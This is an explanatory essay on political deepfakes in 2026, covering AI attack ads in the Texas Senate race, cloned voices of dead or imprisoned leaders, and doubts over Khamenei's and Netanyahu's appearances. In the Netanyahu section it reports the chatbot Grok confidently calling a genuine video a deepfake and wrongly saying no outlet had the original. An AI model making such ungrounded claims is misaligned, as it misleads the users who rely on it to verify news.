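James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, faced AI-generated attacks for most of 2026. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of him talking to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Daniel Dale quotes an assessment of it as "hyper-realistic". In June, a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more videos. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one of them, viewed millions of times, in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody from *The Sound of Music*.

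Early in September, James Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, posted an advertisement that was harder to classify because it used partly authentic words in a performance that never took place. It shows an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while he delivers a monologue on God and gender. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) calls this a fictional sermon. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that the script drew on Talarico's real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, but that the makers had joined remarks from different occasions, dropped some of the context and changed some of the wording.

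This mixture makes a denial awkward. Connolly could settle the matter by saying that she had not withdrawn. If Talarico had said "I never said that", Paxton could have replied with a genuine clip of one of the remarks. Talarico instead attacked the technique, saying that he had tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Later he answered particular claims. In one ad, he walks among television sets playing the attack ads and says that he doesn't support sex-change surgery for children (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Another of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

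It is hard to say how many Texans saw the Paxton ad, but those who did saw it among many others. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), from a university group that tracks political advertising, put spending on the race at over $112 million in less than three weeks of September. Outside groups accounted for 82.5% of that total. Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising in that period, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party.

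The second Texan fake impersonated an accuser. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former pupil of Talarico, who was once a schoolteacher, said Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012. The videos passed 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) puts the total at close to a million. Those figures could include X users anywhere in the world, so they don't show how many Texas voters watched.

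The real former pupil quickly rebutted the videos, telling the fact-checking site Lead Stories on 21 October that he was not the man in them. The same day Graphika, a company that studies influence operations, attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, and judged them very likely to be deepfakes. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also attributed them to Storm-1516.

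Storm-1516 had tried the same story before. In October 2024 it circulated a video in which a man using a former student's identity made an accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Early reports called the video a deepfake, but according to the AI Incident Database, later analysis found that it was an ordinary impersonation made without AI. Storm-1516 evidently cares more about the story than the technology. But because the forgers used a real person's name, fact-checkers had someone they could call.

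Talarico won on 3 November and became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) gives his share of the vote as 60%, an election-night figure that later counting may have changed. Radcliffe attributes the win to his appeal to churchgoers and young voters, some Republicans' unease about Paxton's scandals, and the growth of the Texan suburbs. Any of these factors could hide an effect of the fakes, whether it helped or hurt Talarico.

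### Spending on AI advertisements in 2026

The Texas race was part of a sudden national rise in spending on AI-generated advertisements. The Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 elections. The figures below are their running count for the 2026 midterms and a post-election total from the journalism institute Poynter, cited in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

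| Date of count | Ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

These sums cover any ad generated or enhanced with AI, not just deepfakes, as Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains. Such an ad might only use a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage. The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and took the spending on each from estimates by the tracking company AdImpact. Most of the money paid for showing the ads.

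The totals also miss subtle uses of AI. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, Michael Franz, the project's co-director, said that the team catches the obvious deepfakes and misses the rest. So the totals overstate spending on fabricated appearances and understate spending on AI advertising as a whole. Deck's comparison with 2024, an increase of more than 3,000 times, is correct, but the increase is that large in large part because the 2024 figure was tiny.

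Republican advertisers bought 81% of the 220 ads found by October, and Democrats bought 12% (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads are less risky for Republican candidates because their voters view AI more favourably.

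### Why a vote total cannot reveal a fake's effect

The effect of a fake on an election is the difference between the actual result and what the result would have been without the fake. Official counts provide only the actual result. The other has to be estimated, and the usual ways of estimating it are poor.

Suppose President Korvin of Velmark is standing for re-election. A poll of 1,000 people puts her on 50%, a fake appears two days before the vote, and she gets 48%. The fake may have reduced her vote by two points, but the margin of error for a poll of that size is about three points either way, so she may have been on 48% all along. Undecided voters may also have mostly chosen someone else, or a bad unemployment figure may have come out the same morning. Even if she had got exactly 50%, the fake could still have had an effect, because she might otherwise have reached 52%.

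Comparing people who saw the fake with people who didn't also fails to measure the clip's effect, because platforms choose what to show people partly from what they have watched before. A clip attacking Korvin therefore mainly reaches users who already dislike her, and they would vote against her at a higher rate even if the clip had no effect.

To measure a fake's effect on votes, researchers need to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who did not. The reliable way to do this is to decide at random who sees the fake. Nobody can ethically do that with a malicious fake before a real election, and forgers don't spread their fakes at random. Survey experiments can randomise, but they measure opinions in a study, not votes. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on one at Utah Valley University, in which synthetic videos shifted opinions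 about as much as real ones.

Of the four cases, New Hampshire comes closest to allowing a proper test of a fake's effect. A robocall goes to a list of numbers, and state records show who voted, though not for whom. If Kramer had chosen the numbers at random from a longer list, researchers could compare turnout among people he called and people he didn't. Even then, with 25,000 voters in each group and turnout near 40%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. If the call had deterred 100 of the 25,000 people who received it, or 0.4 percentage points, the comparison would probably not show it.

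Audience size can still put a useful upper limit on a fake's effect where the audience was small and the winning margin large, as in Ireland and New Hampshire. It can't for Slovakia, where the audience is unknown, or for Texas, where some of the fakes had millions of views.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

Shortly after the midterms, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists in the story said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and did badly, which is consistent with the headline but doesn't prove it. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and Republicans might have done better or worse without the ads.

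One of the stronger reasons to think the fears were exaggerated is that political advertising persuades very few people. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. A deepfake would have to be more persuasive than an honest attack ad to change many votes.

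Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that increasing the quantity or quality of misinformation changes little. Falsehoods were already abundant before generative AI, and most people see few of them because they mostly read mainstream news. The people who consume a lot of misinformation generally want it and can already find as much as they like.

Both arguments apply best to fakes that try to change people's minds about a candidate. Kalla and Broockman found an exception where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who could be persuaded. A forger can invent such a position, while real attack ads have to use ones the candidate holds. The Irish and New Hampshire fakes only needed supporters to believe a false statement about the voting itself, not to change their opinion of Connolly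 or Biden. The research on persuasion has little bearing on fakes of that kind.

Other critics worry less about election results. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that the main harm is the liar's dividend, not people being duped. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said that a clip can leave negative feelings about a politician even when viewers know it is synthetic. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time rebutting falsehoods and less on their own platforms. These concerns are reasonable, but they differ from the prediction that a deepfake would swing a major election, and Persily's view is partly a concession that the prediction was wrong.

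Opinion polls don't settle whether faked ads change votes. A Marist survey in March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. They were probably right, but misinformation can spread without changing votes. Greenwood reports another poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to fake an opponent's words. Democrats hoped this disapproval would turn into votes against Paxton. It might have, but voters have long told pollsters they dislike negative advertising, and campaigns still use it.

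Present evidence suggests that the fear of one spectacular fake overturning a national result is exaggerated, but a cheap fake released shortly before a very close vote still looks like a real risk. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If a robocall to 25,000 of Al Gore's supporters there had kept one in forty at home, Gore would have lost 625 votes, more than that margin, and the count would have looked normal.

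## How are dead, jailed and unseen leaders made to appear?

A leader who is dead, in prison or in hiding can't publicly disown a fake the way Catherine Connolly did in Ireland. Other people speak for the leader, and the public has few ways to check what they say.

In a hypothetical case, President Korvin is out of reach in a clinic after a stroke. Her chief of staff releases a New Year greeting in her cloned voice that also dismisses the defence minister. If Korvin were still appearing in public, the minister or a reporter could ask her about the order. Because she isn't, the chief of staff controls both the order and every way of checking it, and has in effect gained the power to dismiss ministers. A typed letter with a copied signature might achieve the same thing, but people find a voice or a picture harder to doubt.

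### Dead leaders in election campaigns

Suharto ruled Indonesia for about three decades, resigned in 1998 and died in 2008. In January 2024, a month before a national election, he appeared in a video with a synthetic face and voice, introduced himself as the country's second president and asked people to vote for candidates from Golkar, the party through which he had governed. Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted the video and said it was made with AI. CNN reported that the video had more than 4.7 million views on X alone.

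Few Indonesians can have thought Suharto was alive, so the video's critics mostly didn't accuse Golkar of pretending he was. Some thought it wrong to make a dead man campaign. Others objected to the use of Suharto in particular, whose rise to power came with the army-led killing of at least 500,000 people. It isn't clear whether his family agreed to the video. Golkar backed Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, for president. Prabowo won easily, but his victory doesn't show that the video helped.

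M. Karunanidhi, five times chief minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, died in 2018. In January 2024, a deepfake of him was shown on a large screen at a book launch for T. R. Baalu, an old colleague in the DMK party. He spoke for about eight minutes, congratulating Baalu and praising the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, who was then chief minister and led the party. According to Al Jazeera, this was his third such appearance in six months. Senthil Nayagam, the founder of a small AI company called Muonium, made the deepfake from public recordings and gave Karunanidhi the looks and voice he had in the 1990s, before he grew hoarse. The guests knew that Karunanidhi was dead. Party workers supplied the script praising their own leader, and the party vetted it.

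A month later the DMK's main rival, the AIADMK, released a voice clone of its own late leader, J. Jayalalithaa, that asked supporters to stand by Edappadi K. Palaniswami. The party had split after her death in 2016, and other former allies claimed to be her political heirs. Any of them could have ordered a clone that endorsed them instead, and she could not have corrected any version.

### A prisoner and a deposed president

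Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, has been in prison since August 2023. That December his party, the PTI, ended an online rally with about four minutes of speech in his cloned voice. Khan had passed notes to his lawyers, the party turned them into a script in his usual style, and software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs read it out. A caption identified the voice as AI-generated and based on his notes. The party did the same in February 2024 for a victory speech, after candidates it supported won more seats than any single party.

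The public has to take the party's word that the notes exist and that the script follows them. But Khan is alive and his lawyers and relatives have sometimes been able to visit him, so he could disown a speech that misrepresented him.

The practice also made forgeries harder to dismiss. Shortly before the February vote, fake clips circulated in which Khan seemed to call for a boycott. Listeners could not reject them just because the voice was synthetic, since his authorised speeches used a synthetic voice too. They had to check whether the party had published them on its own channels.

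A clone can't show that a prisoner is alive, because the software works just as well after he dies. Rumours of Khan's death spread in November 2025. His sister Uzma visited him on 2 December and told reporters that he was physically well but in isolation. Her account was convincing because she opposes the government that holds him and had no reason to hide his death.

In late August 2023, four months into Sudan's civil war, an anonymous TikTok account called The Voice of Sudan began posting clips of an unauthorised clone of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army overthrew in 2019. The account described the clips as leaked recordings. Al-Bashir had not been seen in public for about a year and was reportedly very ill. The clips drew hundreds of thousands of views.

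BBC journalists found that one recording attributed to al-Bashir matched a broadcast made a few days earlier by a Sudanese political commentator known as Al Insirafi. Someone had probably put the commentator's speech through voice-conversion software. TikTok removed the account after the BBC asked about it. Al-Bashir played no part in exposing the fake, and the journalists could not have matched it to an earlier broadcast if the forger had written an original script.

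### Mojtaba Khamenei, March to December 2026

The fullest example comes from Iran. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 March that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that fills the post, had chosen his son Mojtaba. Mojtaba was reportedly injured in the same attack. A post on X claiming that he was dead drew 2.6 million views, and DW rated it false.

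The new leader made no televised speech. Presenters read out his messages, and were still doing so in December, according to Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026). Nobody could mistake a newsreader for the Supreme Leader, so this is not a fabricated appearance, but viewers can tell only that somebody gave the newsreader a text.

The first widely published portrait, which ran in Iranian media and on a new X account in Khamenei's name, did involve AI. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* cites Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who reported that Google's SynthID system had found a watermark left by Google's AI tools. An image search then found the apparent original, a photograph several years old of Khamenei among other people at a pro-government rally. Someone had removed the other people and altered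 the background. The headline's "AI-generated" is therefore wrong, or at least misleading, because the portrait was an edited photograph of him. The watermark showed that an AI tool had processed the file, but identifying the changes required the original.

Other people made fakes to mock the new leader. In one clip from 10 March, a crowd cheers a cardboard cutout of him. Tereszcuk (2026), in the Lead Stories article *Fact Check*, found that the original video showed a framed photograph instead.

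On 20 March the state broadcaster IRIB released a video of Khamenei teaching religion to pupils (Republic World, *Iran Releases Undated Video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026). IRIB described it as "published for the first time" and gave no recording date. That description could be true of an old recording, but a hurried viewer could easily think the video was new.

The most elaborate fake, a 45-second video posted on X on 5 April, shows Khamenei walking into a military operations room that displays a large image of Israel's Dimona nuclear site. IBTimes UK's *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the video had 2.6 million views and that X flagged it as AI-generated. Faces were blurred, the lighting was unnatural and the picture glitched between frames. A Hindustan Times analysis suggested that the makers had swapped a new face onto old footage of Ali Khamenei. If so, they altered a real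 recording instead of generating the whole scene, though both methods produce deepfakes.

It is less certain that no official shared the video. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, another Lead Stories article, found no evidence that a government account had posted it. Al Bawaba's *Iran posts first video of Mojtaba Khamenei inside military operations room* (2026) reports that Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, shared it first. Payne describes searches of Google News and Yahoo News, which could miss a post on X. Al Bawaba doesn't explain how it knew the account was Zolfaghari's. The silence of state media is better evidence, because Iranian television would hardly have ignored the leader's first appearance.

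Ali Khamenei's funeral in July led to a simpler mistake, when millions watched clips that supposedly showed his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, among the mourners. Mojtaba stayed away from the main ceremonies and did not send even a written message, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). *Mojtaba Khamenei's "funeral appearance" sparks online frenzy* (Al Bawaba, 2026) reports that Al Jazeera's open-source investigators traced the footage to an Instagram upload, which pro-Iranian accounts had recut to look like news coverage. A cinematographer who filmed the burial said the man was a photographer who looked very like Mojtaba. A deepfake detector would not have caught the mistake because the footage was real and recent.

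On 11 July the leader's office released a photograph and said he was in good health. Phoenix TV's *伊朗发布最高领袖穆杰塔巴的全新照片* (2026) notes that the date of the picture was unknown. The office published another "new" photograph on 10 August, also undated. Gooya News' *تصویر تازه‌ای از مجتبی خامنه ای منتشر شد* (2026) notes that "new" could mean newly taken or newly published. The shape of the chair made some people wonder whether he was in a wheelchair, but the picture was too tightly cropped to tell.

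Between the two photographs, on 8 August, the semi-official news agency Mehr published a 12-second video of Khamenei talking to a group of men. Mehr did not specify the date, the place or the other people, according to Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026). A religious chant on the soundtrack covered his words. Israelinfo's *«Первое видео» с Моджтабой Хаменеи оказалось старыми кадрами из Кума* reported that Mehr promoted the clip as new on social media, but captioned it on its Persian website as a little-known video of a lesson. Jason Brodsky of the American pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran identified it as pre-war footage that had already circulated in March. His group campaigns against the Iranian government, but Mehr's caption supports him. The Free Press Journal nevertheless described the other men as officials and advisers, which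 made the lesson sound like a recent meeting.

The next day a deputy head of the Basij, a paramilitary force, promised footage of Khamenei in the streets and with military commanders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. Around 25 August, the Fars news agency released a video of him at prayer with a group before a discussion. Webindia123's *Iranian media releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) cites a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that this footage, too, was from before he became leader. If that is right, even a clear recording of his voice in it would not show that he was alive in August.

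Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that, by 6 December, Khamenei had made no public appearance or video address since taking office. He had communicated only through written statements, some in handwriting attributed to him. In late October the judiciary announced that its chief had met Khamenei, but it released no footage and did not say when or where they met. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that he had still never met Khamenei, though he insisted that Khamenei was in full control and was unavailable for security reasons.

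| Material, 2026 | Who published it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait, March | Iranian media and an X account in his name | Old photograph, edited with AI |
| Cardboard cutout, 10 March | X user | Deepfake based on real footage |
| Lesson, 20 March | State broadcaster | Undated archive footage |
| Operations room, 5 April | X accounts; official involvement disputed | AI-generated or face-swapped |
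| Funeral clips, July | Social media accounts | Genuine and recent, but a different man |
| Photographs, 11 July and 10 August | Leader's office | Undated |
| Conversation, 8 August | Mehr | Genuine, from before the war |
| Group at prayer, about 25 August | Fars | Reportedly from before he became leader |

### What would count as proof of life?

The portrait is the only official release in the table in which anyone has reported the use of AI. Iranian officials could probably have forged a convincing address, since the tools are cheap and recordings of Khamenei's lectures exist. Perhaps they feared that a fake, if exposed, would convince everyone that he was dead, whereas they could defend an old lecture as archive material. Or he may be alive and content to govern in writing.

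The leader's staff could release a video of an old lecture just as easily if he were dead, so such a video shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether he is alive. The lack of recent footage is evidence that he is dead or incapacitated, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of there being no recent footage is 100% if he is dead or incapacitated, and 50% if he is well but hiding from the air forces that killed his father. The lack of footage then doubles the odds that he is dead or incapacitated (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2), which would raise an initial estimate of 10% to about 18%.

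Hamshahri, a newspaper owned by Tehran's city government, has defended the lack of even an audio recording of Mojtaba Khamenei. It argues that audio could reveal his location and state of health, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran avoiding release of Mojtaba Khamenei audio fearing he may be located*. Possible clues include room echo, background noise, the hum of the power supply, the microphone's characteristics and his breathing. Forensic examiners can sometimes date a recording by comparing small fluctuations in this hum with records from the power grid.

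Gooya News' *دلایل عدم انتشار پیام‌های صوتی مجتبی خامنه‌ای از دید روزنامه همشهری* (2026) includes the objection that Hamshahri doesn't explain why technicians couldn't remove these traces first. They could probably remove many of them, but the same traces could help outsiders establish that a recording was recent and genuine. Cleaning the audio would therefore make it safer for Khamenei but less useful as proof of life.

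Independent witnesses could be more convincing than a recording, but most of those who say they have met Khamenei are officials who depend on his authority, and their accounts vary. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 21 July that contact with Khamenei was increasing daily, and in early August that it was very difficult. Later that month he called Khamenei completely healthy, citing his ability to sit and talk for seven or eight hours. The opposition site IranWire, citing two sources close to the government, had reported that Khamenei had met no member of the government since the strike. Donald Trump said in August that he thought Khamenei was alive but very seriously wounded. Trump offered no evidence, but his opinion deserves some weight because he had access to American intelligence and no obvious motive to reassure Iranians. Even a recent video might not have settled the dispute, since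 many people thought Benjamin Netanyahu's genuine proof-of-life videos were AI-generated.

It is hard to tell who makes decisions in Khamenei's name. Araghchi said in July that a six-member committee had led Iran's nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. The Saudi broadcaster Al Hadath quoted an Israeli defence source who claimed that Ahmad Vahidi and senior officers of the Revolutionary Guards were writing the leader's statements. An anonymous source from an enemy state is poor evidence, but Khamenei could weaken the claim by speaking in public. Until he does, Iranians can't rule out that his staff are in the same position as Korvin's.

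### Who can consent for an absent leader?

Khan's party says he wrote the notes for his speeches, so he apparently consented to them. Al-Bashir's impersonator had no one's permission. Suharto and Karunanidhi were dead and could not consent, so people in their parties decided for them.

There is a reasonable case for allowing this. A labelled video of a dead leader resembles a biographical film or an actor's performance at a memorial, and the audience knows that the leader is dead. Relatives and colleagues know better than strangers what the person would have liked. Parties also invoked their dead founders long before AI, and a DMK politician can say without anyone's permission that Karunanidhi would have been proud of his son.

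A politician who says Karunanidhi would be proud is giving an opinion, and listeners can disagree with it. When Karunanidhi himself seems to say "I am proud" in a deepfake, the same guess is presented as his own view. An AI label doesn't fix this, because viewers learn from it how the video was made but not that somebody else invented the opinion. Suharto, for example, died sixteen years before the 2024 election and left no view on Golkar's candidates in it. The relatives and colleagues who consent to such a video may also benefit from it, as in Tamil Nadu.

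A translation is much easier to defend. In December 2023 Narendra Modi told an audience in Varanasi that AI was translating his Hindi speech into Tamil as he spoke. The words were his, and anyone who knew both languages could check the result. Translating a dead leader's recorded speech would be nearly as safe, because people could still compare it with the original.

Leaders could also leave instructions about the use of their voice and face, and some laws on likeness let heirs give permission. Such permission would settle who may make a clone, but it wouldn't show what a dead leader would have thought of a candidate who emerged later. A stricter rule would let a clone say only what the person had said or approved, with the source published alongside. Khan's speeches could meet that standard if the party released his notes, though that might expose him or his lawyers to reprisals. Karunanidhi's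 speech at the book launch could meet it only if the praise for his son came from something he had said while alive.

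## What happens when a real appearance is taken for a fake?

In March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu appeared on video four times in six days, but many people still suspected that he was dead. Many suspected the same of Mojtaba Khamenei, whom Iranian officials kept off camera.

People call real recordings fake for two different reasons. Sometimes the person shown has something to hide, as when President Korvin's spokesman dismisses the film of her accepting cash. This is strategic denial, and any support it preserves for her is the liar's dividend. In other cases, the person shown insists the recording is real, but an audience that distrusts that person does not believe it. Netanyahu wanted people to accept his videos as real and gained nothing from their doubts, so the term "liar's dividend" does not apply to his case.

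### Netanyahu's proof-of-life videos

The rumours began before any of the disputed videos. On 9 March, in the second week of the war with Iran, posts claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how other events then seemed to fit the story. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a meeting of the military cabinet. The same day, someone posted an apparently AI-generated video of a man resembling him lying on rubble.

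On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war and took reporters' questions over a video link. In one blurred still, his right hand seems to have six fingers. Social media users reasoned that the video was AI-generated, because AI generators get hands wrong, and concluded that he was dead. Even an AI-generated video would not have shown that he was dead, because a living prime minister's staff can also use AI. Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) reported the next day that the full video showed a normal hand throughout. A trick of the light had probably made part of his palm look like a finger.

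Also on 13 March, X users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the still. Grok replied that it showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact", and that no mainstream outlet seemed to have the original video. But the Israeli Government Press Office had put the whole briefing on YouTube, and Reuters, Bloomberg and Al Jazeera had reported on it. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an investigation for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2026) argues that Grok made a human mistake look like a technical finding.

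Netanyahu's team answered on 15 March with a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He orders coffee, jokes about his reported death and holds up both hands to show five fingers on each. The joke also dated the video, unlike the footage of Khamenei, which nobody could date. But viewers now pointed to coffee that stayed suspiciously still in the cup, a pocket that seemed to jump and coffee stains that vanished. Some thought a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok's replies labelled this video a deepfake as well.

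On 16 March he posted another video, in which he chats with people outdoors and poses for pictures. This time a ring on his finger seemed to disappear partway through. A Community Note on X cited the ring and called the footage fake. X displays these user-written corrections when raters who usually disagree with one another find them helpful. This rule is meant to keep out claims that appeal to only one political camp, but it offers less protection against an optical illusion, which can fool people in every camp.

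On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said Donald Trump had asked him to make sure the prime minister was all right. Netanyahu confirmed he was alive and held up his hands again.

By then there was good evidence that the café video was real. BOOM had sent it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service of the human rights group Witness, which passed it to three independent expert teams. All three checked the lip movements, the sound, the face and the way he moved, found no significant sign of AI manipulation, and judged the video "very likely authentic". GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the forensic scientist Hany Farid, also found no sign of AI.

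Tuquero reports that two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed the videos, though they did establish that the screen in the café showed a date in 2026. Mixed results are not very surprising. If an examiner runs ten independent detectors on a genuine clip, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one flags the clip is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

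The evidence from outside the video file was at least as good as the forensic analysis. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video matched those in a video the café's designers had published six months earlier. A forger could have copied the room, but would also have needed the café's staff to take part in the deception.

Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That may be true of the users who replied to his posts, but their replies aren't a reliable measure of what the wider public thought. The monitoring tool Rolli IQ found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count may include posts that mocked or denied the claim.

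### Why genuine videos look wrong

Each "anomaly" had an ordinary explanation. Most came from compression, which shrinks video files. A compressed video stores only some frames as complete pictures. For the frames in between, it stores instructions for shifting and adjusting small blocks of an earlier picture. Compression may erase a faint ripple on dark coffee, so the surface looks frozen. A patch of cloth can move with the wrong block and snap back at the next complete picture, so a pocket seems to jump. A thin ring can blur into the finger for several frames.

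The vanishing stains came from a jump cut, where an editor removes a stretch of footage and joins the ends. The experts attributed the smooth skin and blurred background to portrait mode, a phone setting in which software estimates what is close to the camera and blurs the rest. Some of their tools also flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. The three teams examined only the café video, so the explanation for the ring is Chowdhury's own judgement, though it is very plausible.

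Faults like these are so common that a determined viewer will nearly always find one. A one-minute video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If one frame in a thousand looks odd when frozen, and odd frames occur independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 83% (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83). For three such videos, it is more than 99%. Odd frames tend to cluster, which lowers these figures somewhat, but thousands of people were searching, and each could pick a different detail.

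This is why releasing more footage did not help. The café video answered the complaint about fingers, but it also gave people a cup, a pocket and a till to inspect. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that people who learned that the sixth finger was an illusion moved on to the next supposed clue. If almost every real video contains an oddity, finding one is almost no evidence that a video is fake. The doubters treated each oddity as strong evidence, and when fact-checkers explained one, they never counted that against their theory.

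Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, calls this "poorly grounded forensic scepticism". The people who do it are copying open-source investigators, who do examine footage frame by frame. But those investigators know how compression alters a picture, and also look for evidence beyond the file.

Netanyahu's government was partly responsible for the suspicion. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the lab's researchers had previously found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Netanyahu's video was genuine, but it was not absurd to think that people on Israel's side would fake one.

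### Gabon

The evidence does not show that a false claim of a deepfake caused the coup in the older example, though the case is often described that way. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad. His government gave vague and sometimes contradictory accounts of his health. According to Gizmodo, critics were soon claiming that the few pictures of him showed body doubles.

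On 31 December the government released Bongo's New Year address. Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019) reports that he looked healthy, but that his right arm was strangely immobile and he mumbled through parts of the speech. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him in two elections, argued that the video was a deepfake.

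A week later, on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state broadcaster before dawn and announced a "national restoration council". Government forces killed two of the plotters and had regained control by mid-morning. According to later accounts, including Gizmodo's, the deepfake claim helped spark the coup attempt.

The soldiers themselves gave a different explanation, saying that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). Their leader called it shameful. These are complaints about a sick president. A plotter who thought the speech was synthetic would more likely have accused the government of using a forgery to hide that Bongo was dead or incapacitated. The deepfake claim may still have added to a sense that nobody was in charge, but the soldiers could have made the same complaints if nobody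 had heard of deepfakes.

Later forensic analysis did not show that the video was a deepfake. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's odd appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. The forensic analysis does not prove that the video was unaltered, but Bongo later returned to public life and stayed in office until another coup removed him in August 2023.

The doubters in Gabon were partly right, unlike those who thought Netanyahu was dead. Bongo was seriously ill, and his government had been evasive about it. But the doubters attributed his stiff arm and slurred speech to software, when a stroke had caused both. Bongo couldn't end the argument with a livelier video because he wasn't well enough to make one.

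### Talarico's influenza

James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate, made no public appearance between 30 September and 9 October 2026. His campaign said he was at home in Austin with influenza. His opponent, Ken Paxton, alleged that he was having a mental breakdown.

The Stochastic Parrot's *A week of flu demands, and the one sentence nobody argued with* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, reports that one campaign, evidently Paxton's, asked for a dated newspaper, a doctor's note and flight details. A photograph with that day's newspaper is the traditional proof that a hostage is alive. Such a photograph could have shown that Talarico was alive that day, which nobody seriously disputed, but not that he had had influenza. A genuine doctor's note might have shown that he had, but people who thought he was lying could have called the note a forgery too.

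Talarico's campaign may have added to viewers' distrust. In *It Turns Out That Talarico's 'Latest' High-Profile Campaign Stop Is From February*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Chalfant (2026) reported that the campaign had posted months-old footage as if it were recent. If the report is right, viewers had a fair reason to doubt the next video, even if it was genuine.

Talarico returned in person on 9 October, at a music festival in Austin. That settled whether he could appear, so his opponents began asking where he had been. On 11 October the influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call. In it, a man asks about Talarico, and a woman who says she is at the Lindner Center of Hope, a mental health facility in Ohio, replies that he seems to have been "just discharged this evening".

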